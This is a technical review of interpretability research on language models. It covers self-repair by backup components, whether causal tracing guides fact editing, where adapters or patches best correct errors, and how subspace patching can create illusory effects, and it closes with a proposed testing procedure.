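The way two removals combine also distinguishes these circuits. In an OR circuit, removing either component alone does nothing but removing both destroys the answer, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. In an AND circuit, removing either component is enough to destroy the answer, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed learned features in threes from a model trained on biological data. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. Substitution would make the joint effect larger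 than the sum, so this kind of redundancy is not evidence that one feature can take over from another, though the features may well carry overlapping information.

Even an exact record of the intact run may not reveal a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then removes each remaining head in turn and ranks these heads by how much more their removal changes the output than it did with the main heads in place.

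In GPT-2 small, the ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues instead first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Across a broader set of mechanisms, the ranking correlated only weakly with measured repair (0.12 on average).

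Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found the connections that four models use to process whether something is animate, removed them and searched again. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job, but it used the same method as the first and, as the paper acknowledges, could have missed a larger, more diffuse backup.

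### Links that do not make a chain

As the three-number example showed, one thing can affect a second, and the second can affect a third, without the first affecting the third. Erasure is another reason this can happen. Mueller describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, which depends on the boulder. But his survival does not depend on the boulder, because he would also have lived if it had never moved.

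A false premise can act like the boulder. Suppose it adds 1.0 in favour of a wrong answer and a later component removes all of it. The later component's output depends on the premise, because it would write nothing if the premise were absent. The answer depends in turn on the later component, since the model would answer wrongly without it. Yet the model answers correctly with or without the premise. Influence does move forward through the layers here, but someone who tested only the separate links would wrongly conclude that the premise affects the answer.

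Tests that look only at the answer can miss the steps that produce an important component. In an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a feature that promotes the next number had no inputs. When Mueller traced that feature's activation instead of the answer, he found detectors for single numbers in the first layer, for lists of numbers in the next and for increasing sequences after that.

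### Predicting which component will substitute

A propagation account with many branches can explain how an error survives the loss of one source, since false content can still travel along the remaining branches. It does not predict which branch will carry more after a removal, or explain why removing a source should also weaken the opposition to it. The read-write account suggests looking among components that read what the missing one wrote or that write in the same direction. Many components may fit that description, so this is an advantage only if overlap between their subspaces predicts which ones respond.

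Ahmad and colleagues tested such a prediction. They used only the weights to measure how closely the direction that the main neurons write matches the directions that each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have a steeper measured response, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

This is the best evidence so far that overlap predicts how strongly a component will respond, but overlap does not predict whether the component will compensate. The measure doesn't include the sign of the response, so it can't separate the 52 directions that offset the loss from the 16 that weaken along with the source. It also correlates about as well with how much each direction mattered in the intact run, so it may succeed partly by picking out directions that were already important to the task.

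The results from Pythia-410M suggest that this measure would work less well for backup heads. If those heads hardly react to the direct input from the missing heads, the overlap between what the missing heads write and what the backup heads read can't explain much of the backup heads' response.

Rushing and Nanda propose a different connection, the "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which several heads can read a signal that a task needs doing. The earliest one performs the task and probably writes a signal that it is complete, so removing that head leaves the task for a later one. When Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, the backups began to copy names. This fits the hypothesis, but the swap also removes everything the layers in between had written, so the backups may have been responding to that loss. They also note that induction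 heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which is evidence against the hypothesis as a general account.

If the hypothesis is right for name movers, the overlap that matters is between what the main and backup heads read. A researcher could test this by ranking candidate backups by that overlap before removing any heads. Gong and colleagues' more reliable ranking requires removing the main heads first, so it identifies the backups only after they have started to respond.

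## Where should one intervene to correct an error?

The two accounts imply different places to correct an error. On the propagation account, it is better to act early in the network, while on the read-write account it is better to change the component that writes the false vector, the vector's direction, or the component that reads it, at whatever depth the model uses the vector.

Both kinds of advice are based on the assumption that an engineer who knows where an error is also knows where to correct it. Zhang and colleagues build their survey on the same assumption, with one stage for locating the components that cause a behaviour and another for changing them. Researchers who have tested this assumption have usually found little support for it.

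### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer for changing a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and gave each a false replacement. For example, the edited model should place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain.

Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. ROME changes the second matrix of a single MLP. Leaving out the statistics it uses to limit side effects, the new matrix is

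$$W' = W + u\,k^{\top}$$

Here *k* matches the neuron activations that the subject's name produces, and *u* is the vector that the MLP should add for that name after the edit. The MLP's output does not change for inputs whose activations are perpendicular to *k*. In the terms of the read-write account, ROME edits a writer, the MLP.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5.

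Tracing was almost no help in choosing where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was for an edit that imitated the tracing experiment by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the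 subject's name.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have accumulated, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. They also argue that finding where the network carries a fact, as tracing does, is different from finding where an edit would best change the answer.

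Overriding is less surprising because the residual stream is additive. The heads that copy a fact to the end of the prompt read the sum of all earlier layers' writes at the subject's position, so a large enough write at any of those layers can outweigh the original fact. This would also explain why edits in the last layer failed. That layer's attention runs before its MLP writes, so no head can copy the new vector to the end of the prompt.

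An edit can therefore come late, as long as it comes before the read. This favours the read-write account over the advice to act as early as possible. However, these edits replaced true facts with false ones, and an engineer usually wants to do the opposite.

### Three maps of the damage from typos

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared three ways of deciding which layer is responsible when a model fails on text with typos. They used five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters and six kinds of corruption, including typing errors, scanning errors and words replaced by others that sound the same. For each layer, they measured:

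1. Sensitivity, or how far the corruption moves the internal vectors. This is 1 minus the cosine between the average vector for the clean text and the average vector for the corrupted text.
2. Causality, or the share of failed answers that recover when the researchers insert the clean state at that layer.
3. Repair, or the change in accuracy on corrupted text when they train a small adapter there. The adapter adds trainable weights to the attention heads of about five neighbouring layers, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

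The sensitivity maps fell into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the clean and corrupted vectors differed most in the early layers, and 21% to 60% of the initial difference had disappeared by the last layer. Labiosa and colleagues call this regime "spike-and-suppress". In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference started small and grew toward the output, which they call "late-accumulation". The exception in these three models was words that sound the same, for which about 35–40% of the initial difference disappeared.

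The difference grew more with depth in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times the difference in the shallowest third for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times for the one with 7 billion and 4.1 times for the one with 14 billion. Two Llama models showed the same trend. So whether a typo's effect grows or fades with depth depends on the model.

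Inserting the clean state helped most in early layers: layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. In these two models, sensitivity (how much the vectors differed) and causality (how much restoring them helped) had correlations of −0.72 to −0.88, so restoring the vectors tended to help least in the layers where they differed most.

Labiosa and colleagues base this claim on only two models. In the other three, inserting clean states at every layer at once corrected fewer than 80% of the failed answers, which suggests that the patching was unreliable. One of the three, Gemma-2-9B, had a positive correlation of 0.39.

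The negative correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. In Llama-3-8B, the difference rises with depth while the benefit of patching falls, and a rising trend and a falling trend correlate negatively even if they are unrelated. The result for Phi-3.5 is hard to interpret because Labiosa and colleagues describe both its sensitivity and its causality as high in the early layers.

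They then trained adapters at different depths and tested them on school maths problems that require written reasoning. The table gives the average change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, compared with no adapter. They excluded Mistral, whose adapters seem to have failed because of a poorly chosen learning rate, and Gemma, which hardly responded to any adapter.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Early-middle | Middle | Late-middle | Deepest | All layers |
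|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | not tested | −2.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues advise engineers to adapt the deepest window by default. They present this advice as a ranking of windows rather than a remedy, since the best gain was only 1.1 points. They had predicted that adapting windows away from the flagged early layers would do less damage. They consider this prediction confirmed in Qwen and Llama but not in Phi-3.5, where no adapter clearly helped.

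According to the paper's summary, the layers flagged by the diagnostics were the worst places for an adapter in all three models. The table only weakly supports this. In Phi-3.5, patching flagged layers 1 to 8, but adapters in those layers did little damage compared with adapters in the early-middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst window was layers 8 to 11, which ranked best on two statistics computed from the model's weights and gradients.

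They propose that the damage comes from "cascade disruption", in which an adapter changes what every later layer receives, even on clean text that the model already handled well. They compared adapted and original models on clean text and found the largest total difference for the earliest adapters. But an early adapter has more layers after it, so the total would tend to be larger anyway. And if disruption alone determined the damage, layers 0 to 4 would be the worst place for an adapter, but a later window was worse in all three models.

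On multiple-choice questions, where the model writes only a short answer, most effects were too small to distinguish from noise. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that damage builds up over a long written answer. Token limits can also distort results on long answers. An earlier version of their evaluation stopped the model after 100 tokens and scored unfinished reasoning as empty. Under that limit, one adapter seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had room to finish.

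### What the two accounts predicted

The strict propagation account predicts that earlier corrections work better than later ones. This prediction held for patching but not for adapters. The account's supporters can reply that an adapter is itself a disturbance that spreads through later layers, but then engineers can no longer use the account to decide whether to intervene early or late.

Labiosa and colleagues distinguish patching from using an adapter. Patching inserts the exact clean state into a corrupted run, while an adapter has to learn a correction and then applies it to every input, including clean ones. Intervening early may therefore help when the correction is exact but hurt when it is approximate.

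The read-write account correctly implies that the size of a difference is a poor guide to where it matters. It did not predict that the deepest adapters would do best, because on this account the best place to intervene depends on where the relevant components read, and the experiment did not identify any of those components. A deep adapter may do the least damage because few components remain to read what it changes. If so, adapting the deepest layers is a way to avoid harm, and its success is little evidence of where the error is.

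### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

An engineer can also intervene after the model has started to answer. In Akarlar's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, patches at the step after the first generated token broke 87.5% of correct runs and repaired 33.3% of wrong ones at the best layers. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

The average for corrections is close to the 12.5% he got by inserting states from unrelated prompts. The 33.3% comes from 24 trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 53%. He also chose the best of 28 layers without adjusting for the number of comparisons. He calls these results exploratory.

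Patching the same layer at several steps seemed to work better than patching it once. At layer 20, the correction rate rose from 12.5% with one patch to 33.3% with patches at four successive steps. Akarlar concludes that correcting a wrong trajectory requires sustained intervention.

However, different parts of his paper give different success rates for a single corrective patch at layer 20: 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% (3, 5, 7 and 8 successes out of 24). In one part, a single patch did as well as four. The apparent benefit of repeated patching could therefore be due to chance.

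Patching one vector at one layer also leaves the wrong token in the text. For example, when asked to complete "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model sometimes writes "Yangon" instead of "Naypyidaw". A patch applied afterwards does not remove the start of "Yangon" from the text, and the key-value cache still holds what the layers below the patch computed from it. Later attention heads can read both again.

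The correction rate may therefore be low because the patch removed only part of the error, rather than because the wrong trajectory pulled the model back. A researcher could test this by also replacing the token and its cached entries, or by stopping later heads from attending to them. The leftover token does not explain why corruption was easier than correction, though, because corrupting a right answer also leaves a correct token in the text.

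### Information that a probe finds but steering does not use

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked whether information found inside a model can be used to correct its mistakes. They gave two models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%.

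A linear probe on the model's internal vectors did far better. Given one hazardous and one harmless message, the probe would score the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between 98% and 45% as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The gap is probably much smaller. The two percentages measure different things, and a better method of reading the model's replies raised the model's detection rate to 72.9%. The way the messages were collected may also have raised the probe's score. A doctor wrote half of them, and 66% of those described hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages in the other half. A classifier that recognised only which half a message came from would score about 83% on the probe's measure. A probe on the first layer scored 96%, so much of the signal may lie in the wording of the messages.

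Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. They tested the first in Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through named medical concepts, and the others in Qwen. The table shows the results at the strength that worked best.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 20 hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
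| Set 20 hazard features of a sparse autoencoder to their usual level in detected hazards, at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Add a correction vector at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Add a correction vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

Each correction vector pointed from the average state for missed hazards to the average state for detected ones. At low strength, each vector caused as many misses as it corrected. At half the best strength, the layer 23 vector increased detections by 10 overall, while a random vector reduced them by 6, so the direction of the layer 23 vector seems to matter.

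But Basu and colleagues tested both vectors on the same cases they used to compute them. Their counts also leave out false alarms among the 256 harmless messages. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care more often, whatever the message, could produce the same gains.

They attribute the complete failure of the autoencoder method to compensation by later layers, but they inferred this only from the unchanged answers and did not test it. A test would compare what later layers write with and without the intervention, or hold those layers' outputs fixed, as in studies of self-repair.

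Other possible explanations are that later components do not read those 20 features, or that the change was too small, since about 1,455 features were active at each token. The software may also have failed to apply the change. This is worth checking because the method also replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which should itself have altered at least a few answers.

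### Swapping and erasing directions

Subspace interventions change only selected directions, so they can test which direction matters in a way that changing whole states or adapting whole layers can't. The most common kind is the interchange along chosen directions that Hindupur and colleagues used. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds those directions by training them until the patched model gives the answer that belongs to the other prompt.

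A researcher can also erase a direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the new state is

$$x' = x - v\,v^{\top}x$$

so that every state reads zero along *v*. Erasing it once may not be enough, because later components can write the content again. For example, if a researcher erases "Europe" from the vector at the comma after layer 10, a head in layer 12 can copy it there again from the word itself. Repeating the erasure at every layer prevents this, as long as the researcher finds the right direction for each layer. Even then, a non-linear MLP may be able to compute the content from other directions.

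Akarlar had tried something similar in preliminary work. He found a direction that separated right from wrong runs with about 80% accuracy and removed it while the model wrote. The model still gave wrong answers, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. He gives no detailed results for this experiment. The wrong tokens in the text could have restored the signal, or the direction may have reflected the error without any component using it.

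Erasing a direction at every layer also hides which component used it, because all the components that read from it lose it at once. It would also remove correct uses of the concept, such as recalling that the Danube flows through Europe.

### Directions that work through a dormant route

A subspace intervention can succeed even though the network does not normally use the chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. From an input *x*, the network computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), then reads that state with the weights (0, 2, 1). The output comes entirely from the third number. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, because its weight is 0. Makelov and colleagues call the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always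 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the output for 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, works as follows:

1. The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that part to the original state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

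The patch produces the right output without changing the number that normally determines it. Instead, it uses variation in the first number, which nothing reads, to change the second, which affects the output but otherwise never varies. Patching either number alone has no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier researchers had not found to matter for the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone.

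| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% |
| The part that the output matrix ignores | 0% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that the output matrix reads. So the patch along that direction mostly worked by using variation that the output matrix doesn't read to activate a normally inactive pathway.

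Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME's. An edit could therefore succeed by creating a new route through an MLP that never stored the fact. This could also explain Hase and colleagues' results, and it is compatible with their idea that one layer can override the others.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they agree that the examples advanced the field.

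The toy network gives this objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the hidden state can turn the "illusory" direction into the "faithful" one. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. This is a reasonable answer for the MLP in GPT-2, whose neurons are separate from the residual stream, but it does not settle how to tell illusory directions from faithful ones in general.

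In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show how to measure the problem without deciding what counts as an illusion. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state, even though the whole state contains the learned direction. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

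The toy network is linear, so the effects of patching each direction add up exactly to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching the whole state raises the output by 4. Patching either (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) alone raises it by 4, and patching (1, −1, 0) alone lowers it by 4. Patching the learned direction works because the researcher leaves out the direction with the opposite effect.

DAS is usually trained to change the answer as much as possible, so it tends to find directions whose effects other directions normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it instead to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess effect disappeared. With the usual training, DAS also found effects at sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

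A correction that works through a dormant route does not show where the error came from, and it puts the network into a state that ordinary text may never produce. It may therefore fail or cause other mistakes on new prompts. An engineer who only wants a different answer might still accept it.

### Testing the writer, the direction and the reader

An engineer can test the three parts of a read-write location separately. One example is the false prompt "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," paired with a true version that has "Brazil" instead of "Europe". Suppose an MLP writes the false location along a direction *v* and a later head reads it.

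1. Build many such pairs of prompts and set half of them aside. Choose the components and the direction on one half, and report results only for the other. Count how often the answer changes when the model simply runs again without a patch.
2. To test the writer, replace the MLP's output in the false run with its output from the true run, then do the reverse. Repeat both tests together with other likely writers, in case one of them can substitute for the MLP or has to act with it.
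3. To test the direction, replace the MLP's output only along *v*. Then replace everything except the part along *v*. If *v* carries the false content, the first patch should correct the answer and the second should not.
4. To test the reader, leave the residual stream unchanged and correct *v* only in the copy that the later head receives. Then correct it for every other component but not for that head.
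5. To test the side effects, apply each successful correction to prompts that it should leave alone.

Swapping along a random direction is a weak control. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/1,536 of the squared length of the difference between two runs, so the swap changes almost nothing and even a poor candidate will look good by comparison. The engineer should instead make changes as large as the one along *v* in many random directions and compare the results. This comparison is still imperfect, because the network damps changes in some directions more than others.

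A random direction is also too weak a control when a researcher has trained *v* to have a large effect. The engineer should instead compare patching *v* with patching the whole state at the same site. If patching *v* has a much larger effect, the rest of the state normally opposes it, and the excess is not evidence that the network uses *v* in this way. If *v* is a direction in the space of an MLP's neuron activations, the engineer should also repeat the patch using only the part of *v* that the MLP's output matrix reads.

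The side-effect test should include true statements that use the same content. After a correction for the Amazon, the model should still accept that the Danube flows through Europe. Hase and colleagues similarly check whether an edit about Paris also changes the answer about Marseille. The engineer should also measure false alarms, accuracy on clean prompts and loss on ordinary text, and should score the model's answers only once they are complete.

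These tests can support intervening either early or late. If correcting the head's copy restores the answer without changing how the model handles the Danube, the head is a good target even in a late layer. If the answer recovers only when the engineer restores the whole state at "Europe" in an early layer, intervening early is better.
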